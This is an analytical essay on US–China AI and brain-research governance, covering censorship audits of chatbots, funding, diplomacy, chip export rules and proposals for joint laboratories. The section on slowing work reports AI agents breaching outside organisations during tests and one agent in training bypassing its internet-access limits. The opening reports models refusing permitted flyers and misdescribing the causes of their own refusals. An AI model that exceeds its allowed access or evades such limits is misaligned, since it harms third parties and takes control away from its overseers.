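Five attempts per leader is a small sample, but a model that refuses all five flyers against Xi and none against Trump is unlikely to be doing so by chance. Google's Gemini 3 Flash refused nothing while its Gemini 3 Pro refused often, so models with the same corporate funder and published principles can behave quite differently. Llama also wrote every flyer against Turkey's president, although Turkey was among the restrictive countries.

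A model's account of its own behaviour isn't reliable evidence of what caused it, as the Oversight Board warns. Gemini 3 Pro's explanation was that it couldn't break Thailand's laws against insulting the king. Some models gave a general policy against criticising named leaders as their reason, then criticised other leaders on request.

Answers to the other requests suggest caution more than sympathy for the rulers. When the models gave an opinion, they were more likely to recommend supporting the government of a free country, and more likely to advise against joining a protest in a restrictive one, usually because of the danger to the protester. That advice is sensible for someone in Riyadh, but the same caution has the effect of foreign censorship when an exile in Sydney wants a flyer, whatever the developer intended. The Board wants companies to tell users when a legal restriction or government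 request has affected an answer, as some social media companies already do when they remove a post.

### How far audits can separate rules from training data

Comparing languages seems to help separate the two causes. A model that learned its politics from censored Chinese text should do worse in Chinese than in English. Pan and Xu found more refusals in Chinese, but the difference between languages was much smaller than the difference between Chinese and American models. They concluded that training data can't be the whole explanation.

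The test does not clearly separate the effects of training data from those of deliberate adjustment. Chinese developers may use more Chinese text, and Waight and colleagues found that training Llama on scripted Chinese news also changed its answers in English, though by less. A Chinese model could therefore refuse in both languages because of its data. Kimi's wide gap between Chinese and English is consistent with Chinese training data, but also with a company adjusting its model mainly in Chinese to pass a Chinese inspection.

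American models refused to write protest flyers even though no Chinese rule applied to them, so refusing to write a flyer is poor evidence of state control. But they almost never refused to give facts, which is mostly what Pan and Xu asked for. A refusal to say who Liu Xiaobo was is therefore fairly good evidence of state control, especially from a model that answers harder questions on other subjects.

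Researchers could narrow down the cause of the refusals by testing one model before and after the training that prepares it for release. If the refusals appeared only after that training, the earlier training data would be an unlikely cause. They could also compare versions of a model from before and after a change in the rules. Pan and Xu's study does neither, and they say it doesn't prove that regulation caused the refusals.

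Even a perfect experiment of this kind would not fully separate the state's influence from the influence of the training data, because the state also shapes the data. Chinese censors have spent decades removing accounts of protests from the Chinese web, and regulators now press companies to change their data sources. There is strong evidence that the Chinese state influences the output of Chinese models, but it is still unclear how much of that influence comes from the 2023 Measures and how much from older controls on the press.

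The audits show even less about state funding, because Pan and Xu, CAISI and the Oversight Board tested no model from the Chinese Academy of Sciences or BIGAI. The academy's SpikingBrain models started from Alibaba's Qwen, so they may have inherited Qwen's political answers. Testing this would take little work, since Pan and Xu have published all their questions.

A chatbot's answers are also weak evidence of the goals of a future AGI. When a model refuses to discuss a dissident, we learn that its speech is restricted, but little about what a more powerful successor would try to do. An American official who treated censorship scores as proof of dangerous goals would be overstating the evidence, and in the Armstrong model, overstated enmity makes the race riskier.

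### Values as an aim of research

A funder can also make values part of a system's design. The agent TongTong has a built-in system of values that gives it desires, and BIGAI's director, Zhu Songchun, wants AGI to be "value-driven". Values in this sense are motives. For example, a household robot that preferred a tidy room to a messy one could decide to clean without being asked. Wu Zhiqiang, who directs the Wuhan institute where Zhu is chief scientist, contrasts the institute's value-driven simulator with language models that only predict the next piece of text.

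Hannas and colleagues give the term a political meaning. They report that the Wuhan project puts the Communist Party's predefined values into its AI, so that the system explores its surroundings with those values as motives and reaches conclusions that suit the Party. In the main text of the study, the developers' own statements describe agents with emotions, needs and motivations, and modelling the values of many agents at once, but do not mention Party doctrine. Both accounts can be true, because a design that accepts any set of motives can accept the Party's. A Chinese institute that depends on state support would find it hard to choose motives that the Party opposed.

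The Wuhan simulator's intended uses are better evidence of whose interests it would serve. Zhu wants it to track population movements and provide "early warning" for managing society. Sixteen researchers at Tsinghua University built a related simulator and used it to study how inflammatory messages spread. Tools like these could help a city plan an evacuation. They could also help police stop a protest before it starts, and China's local governments already buy facial recognition for similar reasons. Zhu plays down any connection with urban surveillance systems.

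Johnson expects the same pattern nationally, with officials requiring frontier research to be "safe, reliable, and controllable" in ways that fit the Party's priorities. Those words could equally describe a sincere attempt to prevent accidents. A system that obeys its operators is less prone to some failures, but also more useful for suppressing dissent. Outsiders would need to see how Chinese reviewers test for controllability to know which purpose matters more to them.

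Zhu's career suggests that funders' values don't automatically enter a scientist's methods. Before he left the University of California, DARPA and other parts of the Defense Department funded his work through several grants. Wu also held American military grants while he was in Ohio. Both men later received support in China to build machines that perceive and act. The two governments could fund related research because each expected to control how it used the results.

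Funders also influence which results count as good. China's brain programme, for example, accepted slightly lower accuracy from spiking networks in return for lower power use. But SpikingBrain's state-funded developers mostly reported exam scores, speed and cost, as a company would. Public money let them try an unusual design, but the measures of success still came largely from a field in which companies build nearly all the leading models. None of those measures shows whether the people affected by a system want it, so state and corporate funders get little credit for finding out.

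### Ethics in the brain programmes

Brain research raises more immediate questions about values because its subjects are patients. A brain-computer interface may record signals that its user never meant to share, and a patient can lose a working implant if the company that makes it goes out of business. The Human Brain Project employed ethics and society researchers, and the American BRAIN Initiative has a neuroethics working group that advises on such problems.

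In February 2024 China's science ministry published ethical guidelines for brain-computer interface research. They cover consent, privacy and independent ethical review, and allow work on non-medical uses, such as regulating attention or memory, if oversight is strict and the benefit is clear. American and European ethicists have similar concerns, so a state that restricts political speech may still protect research subjects much as other states do. But the guidelines don't show how often hospitals follow them, and officials have a reason to be lenient because China wants to bring implants to market quickly.

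The guidelines also don't address the programme's longer-term aim of building brain-inspired AGI. Consent forms and privacy rules protect the person who wears a device, but they don't establish what goals such a system should have or who should choose them.

### Who pays for safety research

Spending on safety research might be the clearest sign of a funder's values if it were easier to count, since such research often brings no immediate product. Work that makes a model follow instructions more reliably may prevent accidents, but it also makes the model easier to sell. A cybersecurity grant may have nothing to do with AI escaping human control. Totals for safety research therefore depend on the definition of safety even more than totals for AI research depend on the definition of AI.

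Public programmes labelled as AI safety research are small. In 2023 the US National Science Foundation offered $20 million for research on safe learning systems, part of it from the charity Open Philanthropy. If the foundation spread that over two years, each year's share would equal about 2% of its core AI budget for 2025. In July 2025 Britain's AI Security Institute opened a £15 million fund for research on keeping advanced AI under control, with partners including Amazon's cloud business and Anthropic. Such programmes pay outsiders who can publish unwelcome results, though a researcher who depends on a company for access to its models isn't entirely independent of it.

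Companies can offer time on the largest computers and access to unreleased models, which public agencies mostly can't. They can also change their plans more quietly. In July 2023 OpenAI promised a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then to a team working on the control of superintelligent AI, and it dissolved the team less than a year later. Other OpenAI staff continued to work on safety. But an outsider couldn't have used the company's accounts to check whether it kept the promise, whereas a public agency normally has to record who received its grants.

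Chinese safety spending is even harder to estimate, because the same budget can cover preventing accidents and enforcing political rules. A Chinese company testing its model before release may check for both dangerous chemistry information and banned historical topics. Counting all of this testing as safety research would make China look unusually careful, but excluding it all would miss real work on dangerous misuse.

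## The diplomatic record: where states and companies have coordinated

In September 2025, institutions from seven countries agreed to work together for 25 years on mapping primate brains. American and Chinese officials have begun talking about AI, but by late November 2026 they had published no rule limiting what either side may build. The two fields overlap, since China's brain programme covers both, but being first is worth much less in brain mapping than in AI.

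### Brain science: shared maps and distant payoffs

National brain programmes have coordinated loosely since December 2017, when representatives of several programmes signed a declaration in Canberra to form the International Brain Initiative. The American, European, Japanese and Chinese programmes have taken part. They work on common data standards and research ethics, but each keeps its own budget and priorities.

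The International Consortium for Primate Brain Mapping, which China launched in Shanghai, has a more definite task. Science's *China launches ambitious collaboration to map primate brains* (2025) describes a plan to record every cell type in marmoset, macaque and human brains, along with the genes each cell uses and its connections. The consortium's chair, Pu Muming (Mu-ming Poo in English-language publications), also helped shape the China Brain Project. The nine founding institutions are in Australia, China, Germany, Hungary, India, South Korea and Spain. A central hub would image tissue, supply samples and run a data-sharing platform, and the other members would add their own samples and maps.

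Brain mapping is such a large job that scientists have a strong reason to share it. A marmoset's brain has more than a billion cells, a macaque's has about 13 billion, and a human's has roughly ten times as many as a macaque's. Members can also contribute different things. The Indian Institute of Technology in Madras is charting cell types in human brains from autopsies, while China has fast imaging centres in Suzhou, Hainan and Shenzhen. A laboratory gives up little by sharing its map, because it can still use the map after uploading it.

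The payoff is also far away. Hongkui Zeng, who directs the Allen Institute for Brain Science in the United States, thinks a complete wiring diagram of a mouse brain is 5 to 10 years off, and primates will take much longer. Finishing a few months before a rival would bring scientific credit but hardly any money or military power. Distant goals also have a drawback, because a government can promise 25 years of support and stop paying after five. When the consortium started, Shanghai and the central government had pledged money but were still negotiating the amounts.

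Political tension has limited even this project. No American institution has joined, although individual American scientists take part. Zeng calls the two countries' work "highly complementary", since the BRAIN Initiative has concentrated on molecular studies and has only begun to test anatomical mapping. But her institute can't collaborate directly. Science also reports that the US National Institutes of Health has made it harder for its grant holders to work with foreign laboratories. In April 2025 the agency barred institutions in China and several other countries from its controlled-access data. China restricts the export of human genetic samples and data, which could hinder a project that needs brains from many populations.

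Rules on animal research could cause another dispute. Chinese scientists face fewer barriers to invasive experiments on living monkeys, which gives China part of its advantage in this field. Pu has promised to meet or exceed the ethical standards of every member country. If he keeps that promise, he will have to follow the strictest member's rules, and China will lose some of that advantage.

The 1979 US–China science agreement covers only some of the work that China groups under brain science. In December 2024 the two governments renewed it for five years, backdated to that August, and limited it to basic research between government bodies. They also added terms on researchers' safety and equal access to data. The agreement excludes critical and emerging technologies, and the US government's 2024 list of these includes AI and neurotechnologies. A joint study of how nerve cells develop could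 therefore qualify, but a neuromorphic chip or a brain-computer interface almost certainly could not. AI developers can still use basic findings, because anyone can download published data such as the fruit fly wiring diagram.

### The US–China dialogue and its two names

American and Chinese officials held their first government talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. The delegations were mismatched, according to Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, because Washington sent technical experts and Beijing sent political and foreign policy officials. Later that year in Lima, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans must keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, written before the 2026 dialogue began, calls this the only concrete understanding on AI the two countries had reached.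 The Geneva channel ended with the change of American president, which Asia Society attributes mainly to how the channel was staffed.

The Trump administration restarted AI talks with China in September 2026. Roytburg (2026), in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*, reported that the two governments had held their first AI dialogue while Trump was publicly rejecting guardrails. During Xi's state visit that week, they agreed to continue the dialogue and set up a channel for AI incidents. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng had done the preparatory work. They are better matched than the Geneva delegations were, but both mainly handle economic policy, so a trade dispute could easily interrupt the AI talks.

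The two governments described the same agreement in different words. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both texts. The White House announced a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", with the next exchange "by November 2026" and a channel for "SI incidents". China's State Council called it a "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", put the next exchange "in November 2026", and said the channel was for "AI incidents". The White House claimed that both sides had agreed to use Trump's term, super intelligence, but the Chinese text doesn't use it.

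For now the difference is mostly stylistic, since Trump uses "super intelligence" for AI in general. But it could matter in a binding text, because researchers normally use "superintelligence" for systems far more capable than people. A government could argue that a duty to report "SI incidents" did not apply to an accident with an ordinary model.

Neither government has defined an incident. The White House fact sheet doesn't explain what would count as one (Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*), and it is unclear what notice each side would give the other (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). Before the summit, the United States had proposed alerts for AI incidents that threaten national security, but each government would still decide for itself when its own incident was serious enough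 to report.

A Chinese scholar quoted by the newsletter aisafetychina warns that one country could mistake another's malfunctioning AI for a deliberate attack. Even a loosely defined channel might prevent retaliation by allowing a quick call. She considers a "sweeping cooperation framework" unrealistic and prefers narrow tasks, such as exchanges on AI safety testing and exercises simulating accidents. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports a similar view among analysts, who saw no major breakthrough at the summit but valued its working groups as a way to contain disputes.

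### What the presidents said in Shenzhen

Trump and Xi met again for about an hour on 19 November 2026, during the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit in Shenzhen. Nine days earlier, Bessent had told an audience in New York that the meeting would advance the AI dialogue. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) quotes him as expecting the two sides to exchange "best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release".

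Accounts of the meeting itself are less specific. Xi called for both countries to guard against AI's safety risks and keep the technology under human control, according to the Xinhua report carried by Global Times (2026). China's foreign ministry said Trump also called for cooperation, but EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) notes that the ministry described no safety mechanism.

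Trump told the APEC summit that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI. A day later he announced at the White House that he and Xi would set up "joint guardrails". WGCU's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers little results* (2026) reports that he gave no details of their content or timing. The two statements are compatible if Trump objects to international bodies but would accept a deal between two leaders. His science adviser, Michael Kratsios, had made that distinction in September, when he wrote that dialogue must not "drift toward global governance".

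Bessent made the most specific claim, telling CNBC on 20 November that Trump and Xi had agreed on human involvement in military decisions. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes him as saying that people should "always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes". In the same sentence, he said that AI should not be autonomous "for major military actions". The first commitment would cover even a drone choosing its route, while the second might cover only something as serious as a missile strike.

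Neither version defines involvement. An officer who approves each of a machine's recommendations within seconds is involved, but may not be exercising judgement. In VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, says commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on such recommendations unless governments specify which decisions people must make.

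The understanding is also harder to confirm than the one reached in Lima, which both governments included in their written accounts. VOA did not find Bessent's version in any written statement from the Shenzhen talks. Xi's published remark about human control is broader and doesn't mention weapons.

Little had followed by late November. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* reported that neither government had explained how the military understanding would work or how anyone would monitor it. It is unclear whether the presidents' conversation counted as the exchange due that month. The two presidents were due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

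At their summit in Shenzhen, Trump, Xi and Vladimir Putin signed a peace declaration that promised a dialogue on nuclear risks but set no date for it. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) reports that Putin acknowledged nobody would have to comply with the declaration.

### The chip rule

On the day Trump and Xi met, a new American rule took effect that restricts Chinese companies' use of advanced AI chips outside China. The Commerce Department had filed the rule on 16 November. Earlier controls covered sales of the chips to Chinese companies, but a company could still rent time on them in a third country. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security wrote in *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) that it wanted to close this route.

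According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's guide, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a supplier needs a licence if it knows that a data centre anywhere in the world will use the chips to provide a large amount of computing to companies headquartered in China or other countries under an American arms embargo. The threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance", at one data centre or several linked ones. A chip's total processing performance is its speed, in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it processes. Nvidia's H100 performs about 990 trillion 16-bit operations a second, which gives about 15,800 units. The threshold therefore equals roughly 760 H100s, close to the 750 given in The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026).

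That is small for a frontier developer but large for most brain-inspired research. At 40% of top speed, 750 H100s would need about two years to perform the 2 × 10²⁵ operations that Epoch AI estimates OpenAI used to train GPT-4. Testing whether spiking language models catch up with ordinary ones would take 10²² operations, which the same chips could perform in about nine hours, or in four days at a tenth of that efficiency. The rule therefore constrains China's language model companies much more than its spiking network laboratories.

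Data centres that already exceed the threshold have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, but exempts American companies that report their shipments. A data centre that later takes on Chinese customers may need permission for chips it already owns, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026).

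The rule may not survive a legal challenge. Another law firm's analysis, WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), notes that the export office used to advise that renting out computing power fell outside its rules. The office had also supported a bill to extend its powers to remote access, apparently because it thought it needed new legislation to regulate it.

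China's foreign and commerce ministries opposed the rule, but Xi still met Trump and called for cooperation on AI safety. The controls haven't ended the dialogue, though Ng (2026), in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, describes them as a source of fresh friction. Bessent, who leads American relations with China, also heads the department that wrote the rule with the National Security Council.

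Bessent sees no conflict, because two competitors can still agree that people should authorise major military operations. He is probably right about that commitment, because it doesn't require either country to slow its research. A joint limit on training would be much harder to combine with chip controls. China would have to stop while it was behind and short of chips, so its leaders could reasonably see the limit as a way to preserve the American lead.

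The controls also become less effective if Chinese companies stop wanting American chips. Nvidia's second-best chip, the H200, is the most advanced that China can buy under licence, and Bessent said China had ordered few of them while it developed its own. He thinks the Chinese alternatives are many years behind. Still, each successful Chinese chip reduces what Washington can offer in a negotiation.

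Under the rule, exporters are expected to keep evidence of who owns a data centre's customers, which could help with a future agreement to limit large training runs. Two governments would need similar records to check each other's compliance with such an agreement, but both would have to keep them, and the present rule provides for checks on only one side.

The table sets out what each text requires.

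| Text | Duty | Penalty |
|---|---|---|
| International Brain Initiative, 2017 | None beyond a stated intention to coordinate | None |
| US–China science agreement, amended 2024 | Both governments follow its terms in any joint basic research they choose to do | None for researchers; either government can withdraw |
| Primate brain consortium, 2025 | Members contribute samples, studies or maps | None announced |
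| US–China AI dialogue, September 2026 | Hold another exchange and set up a channel, with no stated duty to report any particular incident | None |
| Shenzhen military understanding, November 2026 | None in writing | None |
| US chip rule, November 2026 | Suppliers and data centres obtain licences | Penalties under US export law; data centres may lose access to more chips |

Only the chip rule, which one government imposed without the other's consent, has a penalty attached.

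### Who can slow the work

The clearest recent slowdowns came from companies. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face during a security test. OpenAI announced on 18 August that it had paused some training of its latest models for two weeks, and it held back its largest planned reinforcement learning run until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). Anthropic's models had also breached outside organisations during tests. The company reported in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had halted external cyber evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

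OpenAI stopped more work in September after an agent in training got around limits on its internet access. The Press Trust of India reported in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) that the company said it would pause all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. Reuters then reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026) that the company had dropped plans to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October.

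These pauses show that a laboratory can stop expensive work within days, without a treaty or a law. But each company chose what to stop and when to resume, and each was responding to trouble with its own systems. A two-week pause is also much shorter than the 51 months that a common rule adds in Gan's race model, and a company that feared losing its lead could make its next pause even shorter.

AI company staff signed a call titled *Pacing the Frontier*. Their signatures don't bind their employers, but employees have some influence because few people know how to train a frontier model. A company can't easily replace a large group of those people if they refuse to continue.

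The Hugging Face attack also showed that a government can't warn a rival about an accident until the company involved has understood it. The attack ran from 11 to 13 July, but OpenAI did not establish until 20 July that its agents were probably responsible. The US–China channel will therefore work only if companies detect incidents quickly and report them to their own governments.

States have the most control over research they fund. Many spiking network teams could not continue without grants, whereas frontier companies could, so a funder can most easily stop work on the systems that are furthest behind. Withdrawing public computing time would have a similar effect, because universities rely on it heavily and companies with their own data centres hardly need it.

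Licences affect private research more. American export licences can slow foreign developers, but they don't restrict American companies training models at home. Chinese officials can use security assessments to delay a model's public release, but a company can still train the model and use it internally.

A government could also limit data centres or their electricity supply. Trump is instead using this kind of authority to speed up construction. He urged American communities to accept data centres and said he would not allow companies to build them abroad.

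Legislation would be the most direct way to stop private work. Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic member of Congress, has called for a pause in advanced AI development and a ban on artificial superintelligence. The Republicans lost ground in the November elections, which may make Congress more willing to consider such proposals. But Trump could veto a bill, and overriding the veto would take a two-thirds vote in both chambers.

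### A CERN for AI

Some researchers want governments to build AI in a jointly funded laboratory modelled on CERN, the European physics laboratory near Geneva. CERN's member states pay according to national income, and each has one vote in its council. Its founding convention excludes military work and requires it to publish its results or make them generally available.

A frontier AI laboratory would cost far more than CERN, whose annual budget is a little over a billion Swiss francs. The Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, estimated in *Building CERN for AI* (2025) that a European one would need €30–35 billion in its first three years. The yearly average is less than 2% of what Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta together plan to invest in 2026, so the laboratory's founders would have to choose their research carefully to have a chance of competing.

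Membership would be just as difficult. A European laboratory could bring in close partners such as Britain and Canada, but it would leave out the United States and China, which have the leading developers. The American government rejects anything resembling global governance of AI, and American institutions have stayed out of a Chinese-led project to map monkey brains. Neither is likely to share a frontier model with China.

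The main objection concerns control of the results. CERN can publish its findings because a new particle has no immediate commercial or military use, which is also why brain maps are fairly easy to share. But anyone who obtained the weights of a powerful AI model could use it at once. If the laboratory published everything, it would help every competitor in the race, including reckless ones. Secrecy would require its members to trust one another with something much more valuable than physics data. The laboratory might also become another competitor itself.

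Supporters can reply that members could publish safety methods and tests while keeping model weights under joint guard. Members could also agree to close or merge their own frontier projects, so that the laboratory replaced competitors instead of adding another. The first reply is convincing for a laboratory that works mainly on safety, and such a laboratory would also cost less. The second requires governments to halt private companies' work, which no government has yet tried to do. A modest joint centre for testing models therefore looks achievable, but a single world laboratory for building them does not.

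### China's proposed cooperation body

China's Premier, Li Qiang, proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization in July 2025, with Shanghai as its likely headquarters. It would mainly coordinate rules and standards and help poorer countries use the technology, whereas a CERN for AI would conduct joint research. China invited other governments to help set it up, but the proposal had no budget or voting rules, so its cost and Beijing's share of control were unclear. At a conference in Shanghai in July 2026, Xi Jinping also called for shared governance rules and technical standards.

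The organisation wouldn't need to own a frontier model, so it would avoid the hardest question facing a joint laboratory. Chinese companies already let others download many of their models, and Roytburg describes Beijing as courting the rest of the world with open-source AI. Members could gain access to useful technology without sharing secrets. But the organisation would have little power to slow a race, because companies would keep control of their newest systems.

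Critics have good reason to worry about China's influence as host. It could press for international standards modelled on its own content rules, which would make political censorship look like ordinary safety work. Poorer members that depend on Chinese models or computing might find it hard to object.

China's best reply is that most countries take no part in the US–China dialogue, although an AI accident could harm them too, and that an open organisation would let them participate. This argument would be stronger if the founding rules gave each member an equal vote, spread the costs widely enough that no single country could threaten to withdraw the money, and let outside experts publish their objections to a proposed standard. Without such rules, governments could still join to get access to the technology, but they would have little reason to treat the organisation as neutral.
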